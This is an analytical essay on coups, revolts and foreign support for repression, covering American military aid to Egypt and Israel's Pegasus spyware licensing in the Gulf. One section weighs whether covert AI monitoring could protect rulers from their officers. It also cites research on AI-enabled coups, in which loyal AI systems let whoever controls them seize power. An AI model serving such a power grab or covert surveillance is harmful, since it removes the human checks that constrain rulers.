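As coups declined, popular revolts and elections became a larger part of the threat to dictators. According to Carter and Carter's *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, in an average year between 1960 and 1989, coups or assassinations accounted for 70 per cent of autocrats' departures, and elections, term limits, revolts and other popular pressure accounted for 25 per cent. Between 1990 and 2021, coups or assassinations accounted for 25 per cent and popular pressure for 68 per cent.

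These figures probably do not cover the whole world, although they appear to. They directly follow a sentence about sub-Saharan Africa, and their source is an unpublished manuscript on the Republic of Congo by one of the two authors. An earlier version of the work, Carter and Carter (2022), in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, cites the same author for the claim that protest has been the main threat to autocrats "in Africa" since the Cold War.

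Worldwide figures from Kendall-Taylor and Frantz show a similar trend but a much smaller rise in revolts. Military coups removed almost half of the autocrats who lost office in the 1960s and 1970s, and fewer than 10 per cent in the decade up to 2012. The share who left amid a revolt rose from 4 to 12 per cent. Most of the rest left through elections, term limits, civil war or death. The two sets of figures differ partly because Carter and Carter count an election defeat or a term limit as popular pressure, whereas Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's figure covers only revolts.

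Whether a ruler fell to a popular revolt or to insiders is a matter of judgement. International IDEA's *A Decade of Popular Uprisings in Africa, 2011–2021* (2024) credits mass revolts with removing Omar al-Bashir in Sudan and Abdelaziz Bouteflika in Algeria in 2019. Researchers writing for the London School of Economics (2022) concluded that senior officers and security chiefs had used the crisis to remove both men, as well as Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe, after years of factional struggle. Both accounts can be true, since the protests made the rulers look likely to fall and insiders then removed them. A dictator who is safe from his generals may therefore survive protests that would otherwise have ended his rule.

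How a dictator falls also affects whether democracy follows. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that democracy followed 45 per cent of the revolts that toppled an autocrat between 1950 and 2012, but only 10 per cent of successful coups. Technology that helps a regime suppress revolts would therefore block a more likely route to democracy than technology that helps it prevent coups.

Coups have since become more common again. In the early 2020s, armies took power in Mali, Guinea, Chad, Sudan, Burkina Faso, Niger and Gabon. Casey attributes this to the breakdown of the united international response to coups. In the extract from *Up in Arms* published by Literary Hub, Casey argues that the United States could punish coups after 1990 only where it had no strategic reason to keep the country on its side, and that rivalry with China gives it more such reasons.

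### Could software do the commissars' work?

China has a party army and could help friendly regimes reorganise their security forces as the Soviet Union did, but according to Casey it has so far mostly sent weapons and has not tried to do this. Rulers do not necessarily need a patron to reorganise their forces. After the 1979 revolution, Iran attached clerics to army units down to platoon or barracks level, where they monitored the officers and vetted candidates for the military academies.

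AI might provide a cheaper version. The argument has two parts. One concerns watching officers, and the other concerns needing fewer of them.

Commissars and security officers gathered information that a ruler could not get from the chain of command, such as who was complaining, who was meeting whom, and which unit had asked for fuel it did not need. Software can collect much of this from phones, building passes, bank accounts and supply records. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, write that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of surveillance. Watching an officer corps also takes much less work than watching a population, because a country may have a few thousand officers whose loyalty matters, and the state already issues their phones and pays their salaries.

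A monitoring system appeals to a ruler because it can be installed covertly. Commissars provoke coups because officers can see them arrive. A monitoring system can be introduced as a payroll upgrade or a secure messaging service, and the officers may never learn what else it does. If that worked, a dictator could keep the army under surveillance without needing Gaddafi's luck, a revolution or Soviet troops, and the supplier might not know it had helped.

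In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought argue that even dictators now depend on other people, because soldiers can refuse to fight and officials can refuse to carry out orders. Advanced AI could take over their work and be loyal to one person. A ruler with such a system would have fewer officers to fear and fewer who might refuse to shoot at a crowd.

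All of this is conjecture, since no study has shown that AI has protected a ruler from his own army. Sania and colleagues examined six systems in six countries, from American licence-plate readers to face recognition in Russia, and none was a tool for monitoring a government's own officers. Carter and Carter measured the effect of Huawei's equipment on digital repression, and they list its effect on coups as a question for future research.

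Searching for coup plotters also has a practical problem, because they are so rare that most of the officers flagged will be loyal. If 20 of an army's 10,000 officers were plotting, a program that caught 18 of them and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the others would list about 100 loyal officers alongside the 18 plotters. A ruler who arrested everyone on the list might create the conspiracy he feared. Stalin got away with much worse, but he already had a commissar and a policeman in every unit, which a government with only the software lacks.

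Competent plotters would also leave their phones at home. The commissar had an advantage over software because he lived with the regiment and could notice when people stopped talking as he came in. Software would still help the ruler a little, because conspirators who can meet only in person recruit more slowly and make more mistakes.

A more serious difficulty is that the people who run the surveillance system could use it against the ruler. The Soviet arrangement split surveillance between the party and the security service, so that neither had all the information. A single database gives all of it to one office. In Algeria, Sudan and Zimbabwe, senior security and military men brought the ruler down, and they would have been the people reading the reports. Davidson and colleagues also mainly warn that generals, heads of state or the leaders of an AI company could use loyal machines to seize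 power. Replacing soldiers with AI removes one kind of potential traitor but makes whoever controls the AI much more dangerous.

If foreigners operate a ruler's surveillance system, he depends on them instead of on domestic operators. Carter and Carter describe how Ugandan police who had put spyware on an opposition leader's phone needed Huawei engineers to help them use it. A supplier that maintained a system for monitoring officers could learn which of them were unhappy. When the Kennedy administration decided in 1963 that it wanted Diem replaced, it had to rely on its embassy and the CIA for that information.

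## Egypt and the effects of American military aid on repression

Egypt is a good case for studying whether military aid affects repression, because the United States has given the Egyptian army about the same amount every year since 1987, through an uprising, an elected Islamist government and a coup.

### What the United States paid for

Egypt was a Soviet client under Gamal Abdel Nasser. His successor, Anwar Sadat, sent thousands of Soviet military advisers home in 1972 and turned to Washington. In 1979 he signed a peace treaty with Israel, which President Carter had mediated. Israel no longer had to fear its strongest neighbour, and the Soviet Union had lost the most populous Arab country as a client. American aid rose sharply. The Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, puts the total since 1946 at more than $90 billion, not adjusted for inflation.

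Most of the annual aid is now military, and Egypt can spend that part only on weapons and services from American companies. In return, Egypt keeps the peace with Israel and lets American warships go to the front of the queue at the Suez Canal. Several reportedly passed through in early 2026, as President Trump built up forces near Iran.

Army officers had ruled Egypt since they overthrew the king in 1952. Peace might have reduced their importance, but they went into business. In 1979 the government created an agency through which the army runs farms and factories, and a military plant near Cairo later began assembling American Abrams tanks. Military companies now compete with private ones in food production, construction, mining and manufacturing. American aid bought the army modern weapons that Egypt would otherwise have had to pay for or do without, but it did not create these businesses,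 which rely on Egyptian land and conscript labour.

The political scientist Jason Brownlee argues in *Democracy Prevention* (2012) that Egypt's alliance with the United States helped keep Egypt authoritarian. Egyptian voters disliked much of what Washington wanted, including cooperation with Israel, so American officials preferred a ruler who could ignore them. Brownlee describes American help with defence, keeping officers loyal, the economy and repression. When Egypt joined the war against Iraq in 1990–91, for example, the United States cancelled about $7 billion of its military debt. From the mid-1990s the CIA also handed suspected militants to Egyptian security services known for torture.

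Brownlee's evidence is strongest on motives and particular acts of support. It is harder to show that Egypt would have been freer without the aid. President Hosni Mubarak, who took over after Islamist soldiers assassinated Sadat in 1981, kept Egypt under emergency law for his whole presidency and had domestic reasons to do so. Fighter aircraft and tanks were also poorly suited to policing dissidents, and the Interior Ministry's police, who made most of the political arrests, were not the main recipients of American military aid.

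### Mubarak's fall and the army's return

Mubarak lost power while Egypt was still receiving American military aid. When mass protests began in January 2011, the army's chief of staff was in Washington for talks at the Pentagon. The police fought the demonstrators, and an Egyptian government inquiry counted at least 846 deaths. The army mostly did not fire on the crowds, and in February the generals made Mubarak resign and took power themselves. By then, President Obama had publicly called for a transition to start at once.

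Thirty years of American aid failed to save Mubarak, his family and his party, but if the regime is taken to be the officer corps, it lost direct control for only about a year. Mohamed Morsi of the Muslim Brotherhood, the country's largest Islamist movement, won the presidency in 2012. In July 2013, after days of mass protests against Morsi, the army, led by the defence minister, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, removed him. Weeks later soldiers and police fired on the Brotherhood's protest camps, and the crackdown killed at least 1,150 demonstrators. Sisi has been president since 2014.

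The evidence therefore supports Brownlee's claim more strongly for the army than for the man who led it. But American aid contributed little to the army's return to power. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Kuwait promised the new government about $12 billion within days of the coup, roughly nine years' worth of American military aid.

American law generally stops aid to a government that takes power in a military coup, so the Obama administration declined to decide whether one had taken place in Egypt. It still withheld hundreds of millions of dollars in cash, along with tanks, helicopters, missiles and fighter aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US waives rights conditions for $320 million in military aid to Egypt*. Obama released the equipment in March 2015, when Egypt was fighting an Islamic State affiliate in Sinai, although repression had not eased.

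Repression in Egypt did not rise and fall with American aid. The amount barely changed between the last decade of Mubarak, when some opposition newspapers and candidates could operate, and the years after 2013, when the government outlawed the Brotherhood and then extended its arrests to almost anyone who criticised it. Nearly constant aid cannot explain that change. The aid could still have made every Egyptian government somewhat more repressive than it would otherwise have been, but testing that would require a comparison with a period or country without aid.

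### Conditions and waivers, 2012–2026

Since the 2012 budget, Congress has withheld part of each year's military aid until the Secretary of State certifies that Egypt is making progress on democracy and human rights. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2018), earlier laws withheld 15 per cent, and a bill for 2018 proposed 25 per cent. In recent years Congress has withheld around $320 million of $1.3 billion.

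For most of this period the Secretary of State could waive the condition on national security grounds. Hillary Clinton did so in March 2012, while Egypt was prosecuting the staff of American-funded democracy groups. The Trump administration redirected $65.7 million of the 2017 money, partly because of an Egyptian law restricting such groups and partly because of Egypt's dealings with North Korea.

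In September 2021 the Biden administration became the first to refuse to waive the human rights conditions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Egypt* (2023). It released $170 million of the $300 million subject to the conditions and withheld $130 million, which it later redirected to climate projects in the Pacific islands. In 2022 it withheld another $130 million but certified that Egypt had made progress in releasing political prisoners, which would have freed $75 million. Senator Patrick Leahy disagreed and blocked the $75 million until it expired. In 2023 the administration withheld $85 million over political prisoners.

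In 2024 the Biden administration overrode the conditions and approved the full $1.3 billion, citing Egypt's help in trying to end the war in Gaza. The next year President Trump paused foreign aid worldwide but exempted military aid to Egypt and Israel (Sharp 2025, *Egypt*).

In September 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio waived the human rights conditions on $320 million in military aid to Egypt because of its "helpful role" since the start of the American war with Iran. ABC News' *Rubio waives human rights restrictions to release $320M in military aid* (2026) describes such waivers as routine under both parties. The week the news came out, Egyptian police arrested six journalists from a fact-checking and investigative outlet. Congress had already raised military aid for 2026 to $1.375 billion and moved the list of human rights requirements from the law to an explanatory statement.

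According to the Congressional Research Service, the Biden administration and Congress withheld or redirected $750 million of Egypt's military aid from the 2020 to 2023 budgets, about 14 per cent of the total for those years. Supporters of cuts argue that Egypt did not change because Washington never used its full leverage. Opponents reply that pressure would only push Egypt towards suppliers who do not ask about prisoners. The opponents' view has some support, since the American share of Egypt's arms imports fell from 75 per cent in 2000–2009 to 23 per cent in 2010–2019, as Egypt bought from Russia and France.

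However, Egypt did give way on a matter that Washington cared about more than human rights. It planned to buy Su-35 fighter aircraft from Russia but backed out after American officials threatened sanctions. The threatened penalty was much larger than losing a fraction of its annual aid, and Egypt had reason to believe that Washington meant it. On human rights, after a decade of waivers, Egypt could reasonably expect another. The same expectation would weaken conditions on any other export, including chips.

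### Section 502B and the Leahy law

Two general laws should have applied to Egypt all along, whatever Congress put in each year's budget. Congress passed the first, section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act, as a recommendation in 1974, the same year as the ban on police aid, and made it binding in 1978.

Section 502B bars security assistance to any government that engages in a "consistent pattern of gross violations" of human rights, including torture, long detention without charge and secret abductions. It also bars export licences to such governments for crime-control equipment, the category that the July 2026 rule opened to Emirati agencies. The president can make an exception by certifying that extraordinary circumstances justify it.

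Section 502B is weak because it has no effect until the executive branch decides that a government fits the law's description, and the executive branch has no deadline for deciding. The State Department's yearly human rights reports do not count as a decision. The department's report on Egypt for 2022 listed unlawful killings, disappearances, torture and political prisoners, and the aid continued. Even the Carter administration, which cut military aid to several governments over human rights, avoided making formal findings under the section.

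Either chamber of Congress can demand a report on a country's conduct, and security assistance stops if the administration fails to provide it within thirty days. After receiving the report, Congress can restrict the aid, although the president can veto the restriction. Members seldom use this power. When Senator Bernie Sanders proposed demanding a report on Israel in January 2024, the Senate voted 72 to 11 to set the proposal aside.

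The Leahy law, which Senator Leahy first put into a spending bill in the late 1990s, applies to individual military and police units rather than whole governments. The United States may not assist a unit if the Secretary of State has credible information that it committed a gross violation of human rights. Aid can resume if the foreign government takes effective steps to bring those responsible to justice. A parallel law covers the Defense Department and lets its secretary waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances.

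Embassy staff and State Department officials apply the law by checking the names of foreign trainees and their units against reports of abuse. The law has had some effect. For more than a decade, until 2010, the United States refused to train Indonesia's special forces because of their record of abductions and killings.

Vetting works best for training, where there is a list of names, and badly for a shipment of tanks that an army can assign to any brigade. In 2016 Congress's auditors reported that the United States had trained Egyptian forces without completing all the required vetting, and that the State Department had no specific procedure for vetting the units that received equipment. The department did not let the auditors publish the share of people it had failed to vet.

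Both laws are also narrow by design. The Leahy law covers assistance, so it mostly doesn't apply to a rich government that buys weapons with its own money. In Egypt the law could block aid to a particular unit that had fired on the protest camps while the army as a whole kept its $1.3 billion.

### Weapons and training after civil wars

Evidence from other countries can help answer the question Egypt leaves open. In *Arming the Peace*, Sullivan, Blanken and Rice (2020) studied the ten years after each of 171 internal conflicts that ended between 1956 and 2012. They expected military aid to make repression easier, because a government that gets its soldiers' equipment from abroad depends less on taxpayers' goodwill. They also expected aid to strengthen the army against courts and civilian ministries that might restrain it.

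To measure repression, the researchers used a score that combines many sources on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment. Scores in the countries they studied ranged from −2.85 (worst) to 1.58 (best). Because most suppliers keep their military aid secret, the researchers identified recipients using a computer coding of about 14 million news articles. They took data on arms deliveries from a Swedish institute's records.

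Countries that had received military aid in the past two years scored 0.23 points lower on human rights than similar countries that had not. Scores usually rose by about 0.06 points a year after a war, so the difference equals about four years of recovery. Larger arms deliveries were also associated with more repression, with a tenfold increase in weapons suited to internal use corresponding to a score about 0.18 points lower. Development aid was associated with higher scores.

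A ruler who plans a crackdown may order armoured vehicles first, in which case the plan explains both the vehicles and the repression. To account for this, Sullivan and colleagues used purchases of ships, air-defence systems and anti-submarine weapons, which are of little use against demonstrators. Countries that buy these also tend to buy armoured vehicles and aircraft, because armies want a balanced arsenal. The researchers used the naval and air-defence purchases to predict purchases of the other weapons, and found that the predicted amount was correlated with repression.

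This method is ingenious but does not fully solve the problem. A powerful army may get its government to buy warships for prestige and may also be readier to shoot civilians, so the ships may be related to repression. The method also covers only arms deliveries, not the broader measure of military aid. When the researchers looked at how each country's score changed between the first and sixth year of peace, the effect of arms deliveries remained, but the effect of military aid was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

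A patron can sometimes reduce repression, as the United States did in El Salvador. It armed the government through a civil war in which the security forces ran death squads. In late 1991, as part of peace efforts, Washington pushed the government to disband two of the worst forces. American military aid continued after the war at about $4 million a year, but a new civilian police force treated people better than the old forces had, even as ordinary crime rose. Washington had asked for a specific change when the government needed a settlement.

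The type of aid also seems to matter. *Arming Agents or Assailants?* (Cutrufello, 2015) compared types of American military aid given to 180 countries between 1991 and 2011. Equipment and other material aid was associated with more abuses such as torture and political imprisonment, while education and narrowly targeted funding were associated with a lower risk of "one-sided violence", meaning killings of civilians by the government. Cutrufello attributes the difference to supervision, because American officials monitor training more closely than equipment.

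Another explanation is that Washington vets the students and offers courses to armies it already trusts, so those armies' governments might have killed fewer civilians anyway. Sullivan, writing for the Modern War Institute at the US military academy, adds that Pentagon officials admitted in 2019 that they had not evaluated whether human rights training changed how foreign forces behave. The most encouraging example in *Arming the Peace* is Iraq's counter-terrorism units, which improved a reputation for sectarian abuse after years of continuous American supervision of a kind few armies get.

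Educating foreign officers may reduce killings, but it may also put rulers at risk, since the main American programme for doing so is associated with more coup attempts. Rulers who fear their officers therefore have a reason to prefer equipment, the type of aid associated with more abuse.

### Patronage in general

Turner's *Interstate Patronage and Client State Repression* (2024) reached a nearly opposite result. Turner argued that military aid alone is too narrow a measure, because a patron also supports its client through trade, diplomacy and economic aid. He combined several indicators into one score for American patronage of every country from 1946 to 2010, and compared it with a later version of the repression score that Sullivan and colleagues used. He expected patronage to make clients more repressive.

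He found that human rights in autocracies improved as American patronage increased. A one-point rise on a patronage scale that runs roughly from −2 to 2 was associated with a gain of about 0.14 points in autocracies and a loss of about 0.09 in democracies. He compared each country with itself over time, across 137 countries between 1960 and 2010.

Turner suggests that an autocrat who already relies on violence may use a patron's resources to buy off opponents, while an elected government may use them to build up its security forces. He also suggests that aid may help autocrats target their repression more precisely, so that they hurt fewer people and improve their scores. If so, a better score could mean either that a government has become less repressive or that its repression has become more efficient.

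The result weakens when Turner compares countries with one another instead of with their own past, and after the Cold War the within-country gain for autocracies is too small to distinguish from zero. When he instead measures whether a country's human rights improved in a given year, more patronage is associated with a lower chance of improvement in both autocracies and democracies. Turner urges caution, partly because richer countries attract more patronage. Washington may also have moved closer to autocrats who were already reducing repression.

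Some of the conflict between Turner and Sullivan comes from differences in what they studied. Turner's score combines weapons with other kinds of support, but Sullivan and colleagues found that weapons and development aid were associated with opposite changes in repression. Sullivan and colleagues also looked only at countries recovering from war and counted aid from every supplier.

The disagreement about democracies is harder to resolve. Turner finds that patronage makes them worse. Cutrufello finds that full democracies that receive American equipment are less likely to repress, and Sullivan and colleagues find that aid does about the same damage whether or not institutions constrain the leader. The three studies define recipients and aid differently, but no one has shown that these differences explain the conflicting results.

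### Studies that come closer to a cause

Three other studies better separate the effects of aid from the reasons for giving it, but none measures repression by governments in general.

*Paying Them to Hate US*, by Dimant, Krieger and Meierrieks, used changes in Washington's worldwide budgets to estimate the effects of military aid on 174 countries from 1968 to 2018. When Congress spends more on training foreign officers everywhere, a country that gets nearly all its aid as training receives a larger increase than one that gets mostly weapons, even if neither country's behavior has changed. It found that the extra aid led to more corruption and to policies that excluded parts of the population from politics, and did not make the state more capable. Doubling the aid raised the risk that a country would produce anti-American terrorism by 2.7 percentage points.

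The study's method assumes that recipients do not influence the mix of aid they get, but a favoured client like Egypt may well do so. The study also supports only one step in the argument about repression, because a government can exclude people from power without torturing them.

*Military aid, regime vulnerability, and the escalation of political violence* uses a similar approach for 1982 to 2010, relying on how divided the US House of Representatives was, because military aid moves with those divisions. Its statistical appendix reports that aid increased domestic attacks on regimes that were only a few years old. The effect shrank when the definition of a new regime included those up to ten years old, and disappeared when it included those up to fifteen or twenty. The proposed explanation is that insecure new rulers with foreign backing push rival factions out more aggressively, and some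 of those factions fight back. Egypt after 2013 fits this description, although the Sinai insurgency had begun around 2011.

The most direct evidence about killings comes from Colombia. As Sullivan and colleagues recount, Oeindrila Dube and Suresh Naidu (2015) showed that American military aid increased murders and political assassinations by paramilitary groups allied with the government. They compared places with and without army bases as the aid rose and fell. Army brigades had passed some of their weapons and ammunition to the paramilitaries. Because all these places had the same national government, a general change of policy in Bogotá is unlikely to explain the result. But Colombia had an elected government that was fighting a civil war, and its army already had illegal partners that killed for it.

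There is fairly good evidence that weapons can worsen abuses in places with recent or ongoing armed conflict, but much weaker evidence that American support in general makes a stable autocracy more repressive.

### Signals of support during protests

A patron can also affect repression by showing support, without sending anything. A ruler facing mass protests has to guess whether shooting protesters would lose him his foreign backing. Jakob Tolstrup and colleagues argue in *Signals of Support from Great Power Patrons* (2019) that autocrats use more force against protesters when a great power signals support for the regime. In Turner's summary, such signals discourage the opposition and reassure the ruler that no punishment will follow.

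Their evidence comes mainly from detailed case studies, which, unlike yearly aid figures, can show whether the signal came before the shooting. Case studies are less useful for estimating how often signals matter. Turner also objects that the researchers count almost any backing by a permanent member of the UN Security Council as patronage.

*Regime Type of Foreign Supporters of Resistance Movements* reports that, in resistance campaigns between 1981 and 2013, governments were less likely to use violence against movements backed by foreign democracies. The proposed reason is that these governments worry about their reputation for human rights. But democracies may also prefer to back movements that face less brutal governments, which would produce the same pattern.

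The United States sent Egypt's generals mixed signals in 2013. American diplomats spent weeks trying to negotiate a peaceful end to the Brotherhood's protest camps. But on 1 August, Secretary of State John Kerry told a Pakistani television channel that the army had in effect been "restoring democracy" when it removed Morsi. The security forces stormed the camps on 14 August. Kerry's remark cannot have prompted the decision, because the Egyptian cabinet had vowed on 31 July to clear the camps. It may have made the generals less worried about the consequences, and money from the Gulf states gave them another reason not to worry.

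## Israeli spyware sales to governments opposed to Iran

Israel has had more leverage over the governments that bought Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, than the United States had over Egypt through yearly aid. The United States could withhold part of that aid, but it could not disable tanks it had already delivered. Pegasus needs regular maintenance, and NSO may supply it abroad only under a licence from Israel's defence ministry. According to a New York Times investigation, the ministry once refused to renew Saudi Arabia's licence because the kingdom had abused the software. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu then had the licence restored.

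### What Pegasus does and who controls its sale

Pegasus lets a government read the messages on someone's phone, listen through its microphone, watch through its camera and follow the owner's movements. Encrypted messaging apps offer no protection, because Pegasus reads the messages on the phone itself. Robinson's *How Israel's Pegasus Spyware Stoked Surveillance Debate* explains that Pegasus can infect a phone without the owner clicking on anything, although earlier attacks relied on a text message with a link. NSO's claim that Pegasus is not a tool of mass surveillance is fair, because each infection targets one phone and a government must first decide whom to watch.

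Israeli law treats Pegasus as a weapon, and the defence ministry must approve every sale to a foreign government. *Israel defense ministry slashes cyber export list, drops Saudi Arabia, UAE* (Orbach, 2021) reports that, according to the ministry, buyers must commit to using such products only against crime and terrorism, and the ministry starts "proper proceedings" when a buyer breaks the terms. The ministry would not explain how it makes its decisions.

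*Cyber Mercenaries* argues that the ministry's export agency grants and blocks Pegasus licences to strengthen Israel's alliances. NSO's founder, Shalev Hulio, denied this in 2021, calling NSO a commercial company and not "a tool for diplomacy". But in 2019 NSO's lawyers had told a court that naming its clients would harm Israel's foreign relations. OCCRP's *Co-Founder of Controversial Spyware Firm Had Israeli Diplomatic Passport* reports that Hulio travelled to Panama in 2013 on a diplomatic passport.

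### Spyware and the front against Iran

Israel and the Gulf monarchies began cooperating on security long before they had diplomatic relations, largely because both feared Iran. According to The Washington Institute, the UAE approached an Israeli-owned American firm in 2007 to upgrade its defences. *How Israel used NSO spyware as diplomatic calling card*, a Financial Times article republished in The Irish Times, describes Israel courting the UAE, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia with secret help against shared enemies, "from the Muslim Brotherhood to Iran". Because the Brotherhood, unlike Iran, has supporters inside the Gulf states, help against it also meant help against some of the rulers' own subjects, much as American help against communism in Guatemala had meant help against union leaders.

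Israeli officials helped NSO find Gulf customers, according to a 2020 Haaretz investigation. The New Arab's summary, *Israel 'encouraged' sale of Pegasus spyware to UAE and other Gulf regimes*, says they put NSO in touch with Saudi Arabia, Oman, Bahrain and the UAE emirates of Abu Dhabi and Ras al-Khaimah. They also sat in on sales meetings with Arab intelligence officers, some of which were held in Israel.

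The dates of the sales are uncertain. Khorrami (2021) thinks they may have begun in 2013 for the UAE and 2017 for Saudi Arabia. The Saudi date has better support. Jewish News' *Israeli journalists claim spyware firm met top Saudi officials before crackdown* describes an earlier Haaretz investigation based on testimony, photographs, travel records and legal documents. Haaretz found that NSO representatives offered Pegasus to senior Saudi officials shortly before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman moved against his opponents. The New York Times put the installation fee at $55 million.

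In September 2020 the UAE and Bahrain established diplomatic relations with Israel under the Abraham Accords, which the Trump administration brokered. Morocco and Sudan followed. NSO's deals helped Netanyahu secure the Accords, according to an essay from the Munk School, and Pegasus also won Arab support for Israel's campaign against Iran, according to Israel National News. Both cite the New York Times investigation.

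Pegasus was probably one of several inducements to sign the Abraham Accords, and not the largest. The UAE seems to have had it for about seven years before signing, while Saudi Arabia bought it and has not signed. Morocco, which had broken off relations with Iran in 2018, got American recognition of its claim to Western Sahara in return for its agreement with Israel. The spyware may have mattered more for getting intelligence services used to working together. That cooperation became more open after the Accords. Israel and Bahrain reached a security agreement in February 2022, and Israel's police chief visited the UAE a year later (MERIP, 2023).

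### How Saudi Arabia lost Pegasus and got it back

Saudi agents killed Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who criticised the crown prince from exile, in the kingdom's Istanbul consulate in October 2018. Critics accused NSO of helping the Saudis track him, which NSO denies. The New York Times journalists Bergman and Mazzetti reported in *Israel* (2021) that NSO cancelled its Saudi contracts after the murder, but that Israel secretly authorised a group of surveillance companies to work for the kingdom. NSO resumed work for the kingdom in 2019 with the Israeli government's full approval, according to two people cited by the Financial Times, one of whom described "direct encouragement to keep this relationship alive".

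The Saudi system stopped working properly again when the export licence expired and the defence ministry refused to renew it. The Times of Israel's *Saudi crown prince called Netanyahu to renew kingdom's NSO spyware license*, which retells the New York Times account, reports that NSO could not do routine maintenance without a licence and that the Saudi systems were crashing. Calls between the crown prince's aides, NSO, the ministry and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, did not resolve the problem. The crown prince then called Netanyahu, who had not known about it and ordered the ministry to fix it.

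A ministry official rang NSO's operations room that night. The compliance officer on duty refused to act without a signed licence, but accepted an email instead after hearing that the order came from Netanyahu. Pegasus was soon running again in Saudi Arabia, and a courier delivered the stamped permit the next morning.

Saudi Arabia could offer Israel the use of its airspace in return. Flights between Israel and the Gulf needed to cross it, and Saudi Arabia opened it to them for the first time. Summaries of the investigation disagree about the order of events. The Times of Israel puts the telephone call before the announcement of the Accords, so the licence might have helped Israel gain access to the airspace. Israel National News dates the licence's expiry to a month after the signing, in which case renewing it would have protected access that Israel already had.

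Netanyahu's office called it "a complete lie" that he had offered foreign leaders these systems in exchange for political gains, but did not clearly deny that the crown prince phoned him about the licence. The account of the call comes from anonymous sources, although the detail about the compliance officer suggests that some of them were close to the events. The licensing rules, the list of approved countries and the court rulings on NSO are on the public record.

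### The people whose phones were attacked

Researchers at Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto, and at Amnesty International connect Pegasus to particular phones by looking for traces of infection and for links to web servers used in earlier attacks. Identifying the government behind an attack is harder, and they infer it from where the operator seems to be and whom else it attacked.

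In the UAE, the best-known target is Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights campaigner who in 2016 received text messages with suspicious links and passed them to Citizen Lab. Cybereason's *Is NSO Evil?* reports that Citizen Lab and the security company Lookout found the links would have installed Pegasus, and that Apple then fixed the flaw in its software. Emirati police arrested Mansoor in 2017, and a court sentenced him to ten years in prison. The UAE also tried to spy on the emir of Qatar, Lebanon's prime minister and a Saudi prince, none of them Iranian, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Electronic Intifada (2018).

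Saudi critics abroad were targets too. Vice's *Israeli Spyware Is Helping Repressive Regimes in the Middle East* recounts that in July 2018 a Citizen Lab researcher found that an operator in Saudi Arabia had infected a phone in Canada belonging to Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident and friend of Khashoggi. Abdulaziz later sued NSO. In August, Amnesty reported attacks on one of its own researchers and on a Saudi activist. Ben Hubbard, the New York Times' Beirut bureau chief, received a link to a site that the same campaign had used against several Saudi critics. Fortune (2020) reports that he was about to publish a book on the crown prince.

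*Private Israeli spyware used to hack cellphones of journalists, activists worldwide* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021) reports that Amnesty also found Pegasus on the phone of Khashoggi's fiancée, Hatice Cengiz. Her phone was infected four days after the murder, so the spyware on it cannot have helped the killers find him. Abdulaziz's phone was infected before the murder, and he and Khashoggi had been exchanging messages, but nobody has shown that the Saudi government acted on what it read there.

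Citizen Lab attributed some attacks on Al Jazeera journalists to operators probably connected to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, according to CPJ, a press freedom group. Al Jazeera belongs to Qatar, which was then in a bitter dispute with both governments.

In Bahrain, Citizen Lab found that nine activists' phones had been infected between June 2020 and February 2021, around the time the Accords were signed. It was confident that the Bahraini government had hacked four of them. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, notes that members of two leading Bahraini human rights organisations were among the victims.

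The evidence from Morocco includes Amnesty's examinations of the phones of the historian Maati Monjib and the journalist Omar Radi. Moroccan authorities arrested Radi a month after Amnesty published its findings on his phone in 2020. Forbidden Stories' *The Rise and Fall of NSO Group* describes a leak of more than 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had selected in at least ten countries, including Morocco. NSO disputes that the numbers were targets. A number on the list is much weaker evidence than an infected phone. The investigation found signs of attempted or successful hacking on 37 phones.

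All four governments have denied the accusations, and Morocco sued its accusers for defamation in France. NSO will not name its customers. It says in a statement, published by OCCRP as *NSO Group Responds*, that it neither operates the systems it sells nor sees the data they collect. Hulio told the Financial Times that he knew the numbers had no connection to NSO's customers because the company had asked each of them. This assurance is worth little because it depends on the honesty of the governments under suspicion.

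### Who switched Pegasus off, and why

NSO and the ministry sometimes cut clients off because of repression. NSO cancelled the Saudi contracts because of the accusations over Khashoggi, and the ministry let the licence lapse because of Saudi abuse. NSO says it has ended several other contracts over misuse. In one public case, a London judge found in 2021 that agents of the ruler of Dubai had used Pegasus against his former wife and her lawyers during a custody dispute. Her lawyers told the court that NSO had ended its contract with the UAE as a result. The victims in that case included a member of the House of Lords, and NSO had apparently not ended the contract over Mansoor's case five years earlier.

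Neither Saudi suspension lasted. The Times of Israel's account of the renewal mentions no human rights condition, such as leaving journalists alone or releasing a prisoner. Israel had strong practical control over the software, because the Saudi systems failed without Israel's cooperation, but the defence ministry could use that control only while the prime minister wanted nothing else from Riyadh. Saudi Arabia also had leverage, because it could close its airspace to Israeli planes.

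The largest cut came in November 2021, when the ministry reduced the number of countries to which Israeli companies could sell cyber tools from 102 to 37. The new list, which Orbach prints in full, left out Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco, Bahrain and Oman. The ministry did not say that repression was the reason. The United States blacklisted NSO the same month, and Orbach could not establish whether the ministry knew beforehand.

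The shorter list seems to have had some effect in Morocco. According to Jews for Justice for Palestinians' *Israel masked its arms deals to repressive regimes for decades*, which cites Haaretz, the ministry refused to let QuaDream, another Israeli spyware company, make a deal with Morocco, and QuaDream closed. A sale of Pegasus to Morocco also fell through.

But Pegasus still appears in countries outside the list. The Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) found with high confidence that someone had used it in 2026 to hack Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a prominent supporter of Serbia's student protests. Serbia was not among the 37 countries on the list. Israel may have changed the list or made an exception, or another government may have carried out the attack.

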